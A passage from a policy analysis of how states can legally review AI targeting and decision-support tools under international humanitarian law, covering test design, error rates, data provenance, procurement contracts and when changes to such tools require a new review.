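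The reason for keeping review results secret applies much less to review procedures. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC pointed out at the 2024 UN event that Article 84 of the Protocol already obliges parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it. The UN disarmament office expected to open a portal in 2025 for exchanging information on legal reviews. Goussac and Liivoja also favour openness about how states conduct reviews, even where the results have to stay secret.

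There is some evidence that reviews happen. Australian Defence Magazine reports that Copeland has conducted them for the Australian defence organisation for more than 15 years. Details in the British account, such as a recent change to require two signatures, suggest an office that does reviews regularly. But this evidence concerns reviews in general. No government seems to have published a legal review of an AI decision support system, even in summary.

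Project ASGARD shows how little an outsider can establish about the legal review of a particular system. British forces tested this prototype digital targeting system during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The British defence ministry says that software that processes target data needs a legal review, and that reviews begin when the ministry commits money to development. If ASGARD processes target data, as a targeting system presumably does, British lawyers should have started reviewing it.

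They may well have done so, but the public record does not show whether they did, or whether they asked what a person can usefully check in the minutes that remain. The ministry could probably confirm that a review exists, and whether it included trials with users, without helping an enemy. It could also list some of the software its lawyers decided not to review, which would show what they think needs review more clearly than any definition.

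## Can performance tests show that a system meets legal criteria?

A ministry that had tested a tool like ASGARD with real users would still have to work out what the results meant in law. The test would produce counts of right and wrong answers, but IHL specifies no error rate to compare them with. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets.

To turn the rule into a test, a reviewer could start with a decision that the software informs, such as whether a building is a command post. The reviewer then picks the error that the rule is meant to prevent, in this case marking a home as a command post, and describes the conditions in which the force will make the decision. That leaves two numbers to choose: the highest error rate allowed, and how sure the reviewer must be that the actual rate is no higher. Engineers can design the test once they have both numbers, but they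 can't use testing to determine what the numbers should be.

### Errors at each stage of verification

Wolf's account of target verification helps with choosing which errors to test for, because it shows where they begin. In legal qualification, someone decides which categories of people or objects the law allows the force to attack, such as the fighters of a particular armed group. Classification then sorts individual people or objects into or out of that category. If the sorting relied on records, the force still needs identification or location, which means establishing which person a record belongs to and where that person is. Soldiers who meet a target face to face usually need only to classify or identify, but using a system like Lavender requires both.

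Wolf offers these stages as a way to think about precautions and not as a test plan. The table takes them a step further.

| Stage | Example of an error | What a test can measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal qualification | The force lists teachers paid by an armed group as lawful targets | Very little, because lawyers have to judge whether the definition is right |
| Classification | The tool marks a taxi driver as a fighter | How often the tool is wrong, if the testers know each person's true status |
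| Identification or location | The tool reports a fighter at home when his brother is carrying his phone | How often the person, place or time is wrong |

A mistake in legal qualification would not show up in the software's score. If the definition of a target wrongly includes teachers, a tool that finds every teacher scores perfectly. The reviewer therefore has to check the definition against the law before anyone runs a test. Wolf found few signs that states intend to use AI for legal qualification, and thinks people probably decided without Lavender's help that members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were lawful targets.

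Classification is easier to measure, but the correct answers used to score it must be defined carefully. Wolf separates features that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, from proxies that merely tend to accompany them. The reported proxies for Lavender included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. A tool that uses such proxies can misread the phone records, or read them correctly and still select a civilian who keeps losing phones. A test that checks only whether the software applied its proxies correctly will detect the first error but count the second as a success.

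The test's answer key must record the true status of each person or object. This is simple for tanks, because testers can place one in the test area themselves. For membership of an armed group, the recorded answer usually comes from intelligence files, so the test measures agreement with earlier analysts, who may have been wrong. Testers could use only people whose status later became certain, but those people may well be easier to classify.

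Identification and location are the easiest to test, since volunteers can carry phones around a town while testers record their actual locations. Errors in identification and location matter as much as the others. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the embassy for a different building, not because anyone had decided that the embassy was a lawful target.

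Errors also accumulate from one stage to the next. Suppose 90% of a tool's classifications are right and 95% of the locations it gives are right. If the two kinds of error are independent, only about 86% of its nominations give the right person in the right place.

### Why proportionality has no pass mark

A proportionality judgement weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an enemy column by a day and probably kill two civilians. The value of the delay depends on how the commander plans to use it. Two conscientious commanders may disagree about whether the deaths would be excessive, and a tester has no agreed answer to mark them against.

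In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, which drew on a SIPRI seminar with officials from six countries, Boulanin (2015) wrote that no weapon system of the time could evaluate military advantage and balance it against expected harm, and that it was debatable whether one ever would. AI has improved greatly since then, and a current language model would readily give an opinion about the bridge. But better software does not give testers the agreed right answers they lack.

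Testers can still measure some of what goes into the judgement, for example by comparing a tool's predictions of deaths and damage with the known results of past strikes. A tool that predicts an average of two deaths for strikes that killed an average of four is biased, whatever one thinks of the attacks. Testers could also show a set of cases to a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers, and check whether the tool's advice contradicts the panel where its members all agree. This would expose gross failures, but it would not help with the cases that divide the panel, which are probably the ones on which a commander most wants advice.

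### Four measures of the same tool

For a tool that looks for targets, a false positive is something it flags that is not a lawful target, and a false negative is a lawful target it misses. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of lawful targets it finds. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems, calls for test plans to include measures such as precision, recall, and accuracy, which is the percentage of all the tool's answers that are correct.

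Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. The tool finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful targets | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everything else | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All objects | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The tool's recall is 90%, but its precision is 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Fewer than half of its flags are right, as with the earlier classifier in a city. Its accuracy is 98.9%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 objects that are not targets. A reviewer who judged by accuracy would therefore rank that program above the tool.

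The phrase "rate of false positives" can hide the same problem. It may mean the 1% of other objects that the tool wrongly flags, or the 52% of its flags that are wrong. Wolf uses it in both senses. If a supplier reports the 1% and an officer takes it to mean that one flag in 100 is wrong, the officer underestimates the share of wrong flags by a factor of about 50. Precision is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to approve a particular flag. To raise precision to 90% without losing recall, the engineers would have to cut the wrong flags from 99 to 10, or about 0.1% of the other objects.

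A more cautious setting, which flags only the clearest cases, would miss more targets. In Wolf's example, people who match a full set of proxies are lawful targets 99% of the time, but only half of the real targets match the full set. Accepting partial matches flags more of the targets but also more civilians. Setting the threshold is therefore a legal and military decision, although a supplier may treat it as a technical one.

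When a tool looks for military targets, a false negative is mostly a military disadvantage, since the force fails to attack something it could have attacked. But a false negative is the dangerous error if the tool looks for hospitals or for people inside a building. A reviewer would therefore do better to describe each tool's harmful error in words, such as "fails to notice an occupied house", than to set one limit on false positives for every tool.

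### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show the tool 300 objects that are not targets, and it wrongly flags none of them. Its true error rate may still be above zero, since a tool that makes occasional mistakes can make none in 300 trials by chance. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 300 trials, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For any test without errors, this 95% upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

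A run of 300 trials without a mistake therefore only just rules out a tool as poor as the one in the example, which wrongly flagged 1% of other objects. To show that the rate of wrong flags is below 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. One wrong flag in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no second mistake, to bring it back to 1%.

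These figures apply to one set of conditions. If the force expects to use the tool in five kinds of terrain and at two levels of workload, there are ten combinations, and testing each to the same standard takes about 3,000 trials. Dividing the original 300 trials among all ten would leave 30 for each, and 30 flawless trials show only that the rate is below about 10%. A reviewer who wanted 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, rather than in each separately, would need about 5,300 trials.

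The trials must also be independent, so a large number of images can be misleading. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose developers trained its software on more than 800,000 frames. If the frames came from continuous film, they would amount to between four and nine hours of footage. Wood and colleagues think the developers probably chose still images more carefully than that. Their point concerns training, but it applies equally to tests, because a thousand frames of one lorry driving down one road are much closer to one trial than to a thousand.

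A single successful demonstration provides even less evidence. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 demonstration in which an AI program scanned satellite images at an American base and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. By the formula above, one correct answer in one trial shows only that the error rate is below 95%.

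### What American test guidance requires

The Department of Defense's manual, which took effect in December 2024, requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers. This is meant to prevent developers from tailoring their software to the test. The test data must include cases unlike those in the training data and may include false or misleading inputs. The manual also suggests measuring how closely the test data resemble both the training data and the setting where the force will use the system.

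The manual requires testers to evaluate the software together with its users. Testers must consider whether users can predict and interpret what the software does, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. A lawyer could put most of these results directly into a combined review file.

The tests assess whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and, where relevant, lethal. Compliance with IHL is not one of these criteria, and the manual sets no minimum for precision or recall. Testers could follow the manual closely and still count wrongly flagging an ambulance as the same error as wrongly flagging a wrecked tank. A lawyer would need to ask for separate counts before the test, because the errors may be impossible to separate afterwards.

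The manual also excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. This matters for decision support because armed forces increasingly want to use language models to summarise intelligence and draft plans.

The manual makes the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI, and for policy on writing requirements that testers can check. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers that office's test frameworks, urges testers to get involved while developers are still designing the system and the force is deciding how to use it. That would also be the time for a lawyer to add a legal requirement, such as a maximum share of wrong flags on occupied homes.

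Testing the users is the least developed part of evaluating the combined system. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. American testers therefore have no settled way to evaluate these teams.

### A test of the whole team

No official source seems to lay out a complete legal test of the users and the software together, but the elements are fairly clear.

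The testers would recruit people who resemble the eventual users in rank, training and experience, since the developers' own staff know where the tool fails. Each group would work through some cases with the tool and a matching set without it, and half of the groups would start with the tool so that practice did not favour either condition. The testers would also run the tool by itself. The results would show whether people using the tool perform better than people without it, and better than the tool alone.

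Testers would plant errors in the cases at each of Wolf's stages. One file might list someone whom the legal definition does not cover, another might show a civilian who matches the proxies, and a third might give a fighter's old address. Separate counts for each stage matter because an analyst who is good at spotting a weak match may never think to question an address. The American investigators' account traced the strike on the school in Minab to outdated data, which suggests that at least some planted errors should be information that was once true.

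Testers will find it hard to choose how many wrong nominations to plant. If half of the nominations are wrong, the users will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would in service. If only 2% are wrong, 3,000 cases contain just 60 wrong nominations, or six for each combination of terrain and workload, which is far too few to measure how many the users catch. Testers could compromise by running a long session with a realistic error rate and a shorter one with many more errors, and reporting the results separately.

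Time limits should match the pace the force expects in war, including its worst days. At 12 minutes per nomination, the figure from the earlier calculation about Iran, 3,000 cases would take 600 working hours, or three ten-hour days for twenty analysts. Preparing thousands of realistic files whose answers the testers know would probably cost more than the analysts' time.

For each condition, the testers would record how many wrong nominations the users approved, how many right ones they rejected, and how long the users took. They should also report the uncertainty. If users catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between two-thirds and nine-tenths. The range would be wider if one exceptional analyst caught most of those errors.

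Wolf describes two ways a user can catch an error. The user can apply a plausibility test, looking at the nomination and some of its data to judge whether it seems right, or can apply evidence that the tool has not used. According to press reports, the users of Lavender checked only that the person was male. This was new evidence of a sort, but nearly every civilian man whom the system had wrongly nominated would have passed. A team test would show how much each kind of check contributes, and so whether it is worth the time.

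### What recent trials measured

The US Air Force came close to such a test in 2025 with its DASH series of experiments. In DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July, seven teams of developers built tools to match weapons to already identified targets, and evaluators compared crews working with and without the tools. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and two of them each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. They were about as accurate as people.

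Robert Claude, a Space Force general who took part, was more reserved in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crews took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans were workable. A tool might, for example, recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Speed makes such errors harder to manage. If 70% of its recommendations were valid, a tool that produced 6,000 an hour would leave its users 1,800 invalid ones to avoid. The department reported that, in one case, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

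DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with American, British and Canadian personnel and broader problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human planners, who took about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains some of that gap. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under stress, with unfamiliar data and an hour to finish. The company behind the winning tool had also reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read them.

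The result is still impressive, and it is evidence against assuming that people plan better than machines. But a legal review needs evidence about a crew deciding which of a tool's plans to accept, and the 97% figure covers only the best of several tools working on its own. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), lists risk, fuel, timing and routes among the things the tools considered, but reports no measure of civilian harm or target verification. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the evaluators scored, so the published figures are not enough to calculate a confidence bound.

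Older figures for Project Maven measure object recognition, which is closer to classification. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began in late 2017. According to a February 2024 Bloomberg report, later cited by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow.

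These numbers are out of date, because AI has advanced greatly since 2024 and Maven has changed with it. Its managers do not seem to have published comparable new figures. Even when the numbers were current, they would not have been enough for a reviewer, because they do not show how often Maven mistook other objects for tanks. Maven's lower scores in snow are still a good reason to ask for results in each set of conditions instead of an average.

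### Whose performance sets the standard

Boulanin asked in 2015 whether a weapon's target recognition would have to be right every time, or whether 80% of the time might be enough. The answer was that the required accuracy depends on the intended use, the type of target, the weapon's expected effect and the environment. That is sensible, but it gives testers little help in setting a required accuracy rate.

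A ministry could set a maximum error rate, such as one wrong nomination in 50. Suppliers would then know what to build, and reviewers would treat similar tools alike. But a wrong flag on an abandoned lorry would count the same as one on a full block of flats, and the same software could meet the limit in the desert but exceed it in a city.

Others would compare the tool with people. The duty to verify targets gives this some support, because Wolf reads it as covering the choice of method. If analysts would make fewer false positives without the tool, leaving it out could be a precaution. A state must take feasible precautions, and Wolf thinks feasibility depends on weighing the civilians spared against military disadvantages such as delay or missed targets. Wolf also sees no inherent reason why AI should make more false positives than people. By the same reasoning about precautions, a state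 whose analysts do much better with a tool might one day have to justify working without it.

The comparison with human performance depends heavily on which people the testers choose. In DASH-3 they were under stress and doing unfamiliar work, which set a low standard. The comparison also ignores volume. If analysts alone nominate 50 people a day and 4% are wrong, they make two wrong nominations a day. A tool with the same error rate that nominates 1,000 people a day makes 40. The tool's defenders can fairly reply that the law judges each attack separately and that the other 960 nominations are correct. Even so, a reviewer who reported only that the tool "matched human performance" would omit the increase in wrong nominations, which a minister would want to know about.

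A third standard is what a reasonable commander would accept, which is close to the "reasonable belief" of the *Galić* case. This standard adapts well to circumstances, since a commander under fire may have to act on weaker evidence than one planning a strike for next week. It also depends on how the commander uses the output. The tool whose flags are 48% right could be a reasonable guide to where to send a surveillance drone, but hardly a sufficient reason to drop a bomb. Its weakness is that a commander cannot reasonably rely on a tool without knowing how often it is wrong, so applying the standard requires the same test results that it is used to judge.

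For a pre-deployment review, comparison with unaided people seems the most useful minimum standard, because testers can measure it and the duty to take precautions gives it a legal basis. It should not be the only requirement, since the existing method may be bad. Wolf notes that if a tool's false positive rate is extremely high and users do not correct the errors, relying on the tool may amount to an indiscriminate attack, and it would be no defence that the old method was just as poor.

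Meeting the minimum would not end the state's duty either. Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 people, and a slower version would halve its false positives. If 20% of the nominations are wrong, the slower version removes 100 wrong names, but if 1% are wrong, it removes only five. Wolf's reasoning implies that the law might require the slower version in the first case and not in the second, even though it halves the errors in both.

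### Opaque software and unfamiliar battlefields

Testers can count the errors of a program that nobody understands, but without understanding it, they lack a good reason to expect the same performance in cases they have not tried. If a program follows written rules, an engineer can read them to find out how it will treat an untested case, such as a lorry under a net. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no straightforward meaning, and a small change in the image may change its output.

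For such reasons, the Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has certain properties. These may help show that a program never passes on a nomination without a recorded source. They are much less likely to prove that it can recognise a civilian, because nobody can write a complete mathematical definition of what a civilian looks like.

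Opacity also makes the output harder for people to check. Wolf thinks a user is unlikely to be able to reconstruct how a complex system reached a nomination, especially in the time available. Rechecking the tool's own data may therefore add little. A fresh photograph, or a report from a source the tool did not use, is probably a better check, and a legal reviewer could favour procedures that require one.

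A confidence bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. For example, 300 error-free trials in the Nevada desert would not establish an upper limit on the error rate in an Estonian winter. The DASH organisers could not fully simulate weather, so people introduced its effects by hand. The organisers also used unclassified approximations of real military data. Both choices were reasonable for an experiment, but they leave uncertain how the tools would perform in service.

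An enemy will also try to make the conditions different from those in the tests. The Department of Defense's manual requires some tests to include attempts to deceive the software or corrupt its data. But testers can try only the tricks they think of, and the enemy has a strong incentive to find others.

Errors are harder to count once fighting starts. A tester knows which files were wrong, but after a strike the force may never learn whether the person it killed was a fighter. If it assumes that everyone it killed was a fighter, it will record no false positives. A force could ask investigators who did not work on the original nominations to re-examine a random sample of them, including some that users rejected. The investigators should report how many cases remain unresolved, because counting those cases as correct would make the tool look more accurate than the evidence supports.

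## What must a reviewer know about the data, and when do changes require a new review?

A tool can pass its tests and still mislead planners if the data it receives in use are out of date. Something like this may have happened before the American strike on the school in Minab. According to Just Security, a site on law and security policy, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school building a military target because it once belonged to the naval base next door. Between 2013 and 2016 the building became a separate, fenced-off school with playgrounds and bright walls, but the label stayed the same. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command then used the agency's data to create the coordinates for the strike.

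凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report that relays American media, gives more details of the Pentagon's investigation. An American analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about potential targets. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that Maven fuses data from many sources and that American forces used it to identify priority targets in Iran. Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

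The investigators named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes, whereas an earlier internal account had blamed human error, not the technology. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts may concern different software, and both rely on unnamed sources. Either way, a reviewer who tested the finished software on up-to-date files would have missed the problem, because the correction was in another database.

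Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using the outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This criticism is of the attack, not of any legal review, but a reviewer can make such failures less likely by asking beforehand how corrections reach the tool.

### Training data, labels and live feeds

Data provenance is the record of where data came from and how people collected, labelled and later handled them. A reviewer needs this record because test results are good evidence of how a tool will perform in its expected use only if the data in service resemble the test data.

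SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in 2025, describes several ways a tool's data can fail to represent the civilians in an area. A tool never trained on images of people in wheelchairs may fail to detect such people. A tool that treats phone activity as a sign of civilians may miss communities with few phones. These failures lead planners to underestimate the harm an attack would cause, even though they put nobody on a target list.

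Labels can cause the opposite error. If labellers treat groups of armed young men as fighters, the tool may flag hunters, or wedding guests who fire into the air. Testing will not reveal this if the same team also labelled the test images. The reviewer must therefore know who labelled each set of data and what instructions they followed.

Data that were once accurate can also stop matching the population, which SIPRI calls "data drift". It reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Suppose a tool fails to detect 2% of people without disabilities and 30% of people with them. It would miss about 6.5% of the population in peacetime and 10.4% once the share reached 30%, even if the software had not changed.

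SIPRI drew on published research, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. This is reasonable evidence of how bias can enter a military system, but it does not show how often this happens.

### The records to ask for

No source seems to set out a complete list of data records for a legal review. SIPRI comes closest, and wants states to use weapons reviews to look for bias in datasets and to check that the data represent the place where the system is meant to be used. The experts it consulted also want operators to know what the training data represented, how developers labelled the data and trained the system, and how the system performed in tests. A reviewer would need to know at least as much. The table combines these demands with some others that follow from them.

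| Record | What it can reveal | Basis for asking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of each dataset and live feed | Two apparently separate sources that are really one | SIPRI, for training data; the British AI directive, for an operator's other sources |
| Date of collection and of the last check | Entries that nobody has verified for years | SIPRI asks for the most recent information; the date of the last check is a lesson from Minab |
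| Place of collection | A mismatch with the place of use | SIPRI asks for data specific to the intended environment |
| Labelling rules, including proxies | Civilian behaviour that counts as hostile | The experts whom SIPRI consulted |
| Who labelled the data | Shared assumptions, or one team labelling both training and test data | An inference from what SIPRI recommends on diverse teams and cultural advisers |
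| Known gaps | Groups and buildings that the tool may miss | An inference from the demand by SIPRI for representative data |
| Links from each recommendation to its inputs | Why the tool nominated a target | Lewis's 2019 question about reconstructing what the software did |

A file's date can be much later than the information in it. For example, a file may be dated 2025 because someone copied it into a new database that year, even though the last photograph of the building was taken in 2012. The reviewer should ask when someone last observed the place and when someone last confirmed its label.

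Links from each recommendation to its inputs remain useful long after the review. If an informer turns out to have lied, analysts can find the nominations that relied on that informer without rechecking every nomination. Engineers can usually make a tool log the live records behind a recommendation. Tracing a recommendation to particular training examples is much harder, so the reviewer may have to settle for a description of the whole training set.

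In *Combat Code Compliance*, a University of Essex doctoral thesis, Afina (2024) treats data as a key point for "upstream compliance", which means attending to IHL before a force deploys the technology. Afina also discusses how veracity, diversity and the use of proxies affect data quality. Afina aims to help states carry out their general duty to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. That duty could give a state a reason to check the data even if it thinks a tool falls outside Article 36.

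SIPRI finds another possible basis in the duty to take precautions in attack, which arguably requires due diligence when developers choose data. Relying only on data from Western media might breach that duty. But SIPRI leaves open which measures the law requires and which are only good practice. A reviewer who demanded every record in the table could defend this as sensible, but would struggle to show that the treaty requires each one.

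To represent a local population well, a force may have to collect more information about the people in it, which can mean more surveillance and less privacy. A reviewer who asks for a better dataset may therefore also have to consider how human rights law affects the way the force collects the data.

### Getting the records from suppliers

Companies hold many of these records and may treat them as trade secrets. Developers also build many military tools on foundation models, large general-purpose models trained by private companies. The company that trained the model may not have known where an army would use it. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many states take this position. States can presumably insist on access more easily when several suppliers are competing for the contract.

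In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) examine how states buy military AI. They reviewed public documents and research, held a closed workshop and interviewed selected officials and other experts. Their case studies cover Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom, which they do not present as typical.

Research has found that states are trying to buy faster by working more closely with suppliers, accepting a basic version and improving it later, and trying different ways to check that a system is lawful and reliable. Ukrainian units can buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of that review are public. British policy limits digital programmes to three years. Some suppliers offer AI as a service with continuous updates, so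 a reviewer may never see a finished product.

How states fit their commitments on responsible AI into these faster processes was hard to establish. Goussac and Boulanin conclude that legal duties and policy commitments require buyers to ask whether they need the capability, to be able to test suppliers' claims independently, and to make clear who is responsible for each decision. They recommend that states:

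- write their obligations and commitments into the procurement process;
- publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing protocols;
- discuss procurement in international talks on military AI.

The most useful point for a reviewer is that a contract can require the supplier to share the documents a legal review needs, and can provide for further assessments as the system changes. For a nomination tool, it might also require notice before each retraining and give the ministry the right to test every version on its own data. A ministry that asks for these rights after signing has much less bargaining power. The contract should also state who checks the age of the data. Palantir's position is reasonable if its customer had agreed to check it, but Central Command staff who expected Maven to do so apparently understood the arrangement differently.

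In May 2026, Bruun and Goussac warned on the ICRC's blog against relying too heavily on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". They argue that companies may not know enough IHL, that design cannot ensure that a force uses a system lawfully, and that IHL binds primarily states. To support the first point, they note that the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin hardly mention IHL. This is fairly weak evidence, because a company can employ good lawyers without advertising it. The other two points do not depend on how well suppliers know IHL.

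Bruun and Goussac want states to require disclosure by contract and to keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims. Buchan adds that the buyer has reason to conduct its own review because it may combine the product with means or methods that the supplier never considered. The SIPRI proposals are not fully independent of one another, since Goussac co-wrote both the procurement study and the blog post.

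A supplier may still refuse to disclose its records. The reviewer could then ask for more tests on local data, which can reveal some of the gaps that the records would have shown. In Buchan's view, if technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewer, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or find that the force cannot use the system lawfully. Applying the same approach to missing records gives the supplier a commercial reason to disclose them.

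### When a changed system counts as new

Article 36 applies only to a "new" weapon, means or method. In Buchan's reading, an existing system becomes new if it undergoes a material change. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks, but a drone doesn't need one if it is only made smaller and lighter to save fuel.

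Buchan rejects the view that states must review AI continuously throughout its life, and cites Australia's guide and a 2023 article by Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders as examples of that view. An April 2024 version of the guide is on an online portal about legal reviews. The passage Buchan quotes extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception, through acquisition, to "in-service use".

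The two positions are more similar in practice than they sound. Copeland's governance stage leaves small changes to lawyers in the field, and under Buchan's rule someone still has to check whether each change is material. They differ mainly when nobody reports a change. A lawyer who is monitoring the system may notice it anyway, while one who is waiting for a material change may never hear of it.

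Buchan cites the British rule to support the material-change test, but the rule is broader because it covers "any change" in a system's use or capability.

### Four changes to a nomination tool

Suppose a ministry has approved a nomination tool and one of four things then changes. The answers in the table are inferences from each side's general position.

| Change | New review under Buchan's test? | Review through the system's life | Combined review of people and software |
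| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained model | Yes, if it materially changes what the tool does; less clear if only its errors change | Test the new version, and review it fully if legally relevant results change | Also check whether users notice the new errors |
| New data feed | Depends on what the feed allows the tool to do | Check the feed and test its effect | Also check whether users still have an independent source |
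| Another theatre | Unclear, because the tool is the same but its expected use has changed | Yes, because the operational context is part of the review | Also check what the users know about the new place |
| Smaller checking team | Probably not, unless the checking rule is part of a method of warfare | Perhaps, if the approval specified how much human control was needed | Yes, if the new team does not meet the approved conditions |

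Retraining is hard to classify without testing the retrained model. Suppose the area contains 9,000 modern homes and 1,000 old courtyard houses, and the original model wrongly flags 2% of each, or 200 homes in all. The retrained model wrongly flags 1% of the modern homes and 6% of the courtyard houses, or 150 homes. The supplier can truthfully report that errors have fallen by a quarter, even though errors for courtyard houses have tripled from 20 to 60. This change could count as material under Buchan's test, but only if someone had counted errors separately for the two kinds of home.

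A new data feed can change the output just as much without any change to the model, so an engineer who considers only the code would record no change. If the tool begins to receive phone locations from a commercial broker, it may nominate people about whom it previously had no information. The feed may also weaken a safeguard, because if analysts had been using the broker's data to check the tool's nominations, they no longer have a separate source.

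Moving a tool to another theatre affects almost every entry in the provenance record. SIPRI gives the example of prepaid phones, which might help identify fighters in one community but be common among civilians in another. Buchan emphasises changes to the weapon, means or method, so it is unclear whether the move requires a new review when the tool itself is identical. A reviewer could avoid this difficulty by limiting the original approval to a named theatre. The force would then need a new decision before using the tool elsewhere, even if a lawyer would not call the tool "new".

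Reducing the checking team does not change the model, the data or the theatre, so it gives no reason to repeat a review that covers only the tool. But it does reduce the time for each check. In the earlier calculation, 20 analysts had 12 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations a day. If the force moves 12 of them to other duties, the remaining eight have less than five minutes for each. Copeland's functional step might cover this change through its element on human control.

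A combined review covers the cut in analysts if the approval set a minimum time per nomination. The force would not always need a new review, because it could bring back the analysts or reduce nominations to 400 a day, which would still give eight people 12 minutes for each. This is the clearest practical difference between reviewing the tool alone and reviewing the people and the tool together.

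Minab is a harder case for any rule that requires a new review only when the system changes, because the danger came from a record that stayed the same after the building changed. An expiry date would help. If the tool stopped using a building's label after two years unless someone confirmed it, the record's age would trigger a check even if nobody had reported a change. However, planners would sometimes lose a valid target until an analyst had time to recheck it.

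Buchan probably has the better reading of the word "new", since a system does not become new just because time has passed. But a state should still keep checking, because SIPRI describes the duty to take precautions as continuing throughout planning, and planners probably could not fulfil it with a tool whose data nobody had checked for years. A ministry could combine the two approaches by monitoring the tool continuously and stating in the approval which results require a new review. A full review of every update would be impractical, because a supplier that updates its model weekly would produce 52 versions a year.

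### Systems that learn in use

A tool that learns in service may have no separate versions to review, and most of the difficulty comes from the data it learns from. SIPRI warns that a system with feedback loops can adopt the preferences of its users. For example, a nomination tool might treat every name that analysts approve as a correct answer. If the analysts check carefully, as in the earlier example, 20 of the 875 names they approve are wrong, compared with 80 of 962 if they hurry. Hurried checking therefore lets more errors through and also trains the tool to repeat them.

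Buchan accepts that such systems may develop behaviour that breaches international law, even after comprehensive training and testing. A rule that requires a new review only after a material change may not address this problem, because many small adjustments may together amount to a material change even if none is material on its own. Afina's thesis suggests an alternative in a section on the need for an iterative review process for machine-learning programs.

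Repeated reviews can still come too late if the tool acts on what it learns between them. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to approve both what the tool does now and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review. That is realistic only if engineers limit what it can learn. For instance, they might let it adjust the order in which it displays nominations, but not the evidence it requires before nominating someone.

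The simpler solution is to stop the tool from learning in service. Engineers would collect the new data, check the labels, retrain a copy and test it before release. This is slower, which matters because Goussac and Boulanin report that an enemy's countermeasures can remove an advantage from AI within months. A force could reduce the delay by running the new copy alongside the approved one, with its nominations hidden from the people who plan attacks. Evaluators could then compare the two on the same live data before anyone relied on the new version.

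## Can a review predict how users will treat the machine's advice?

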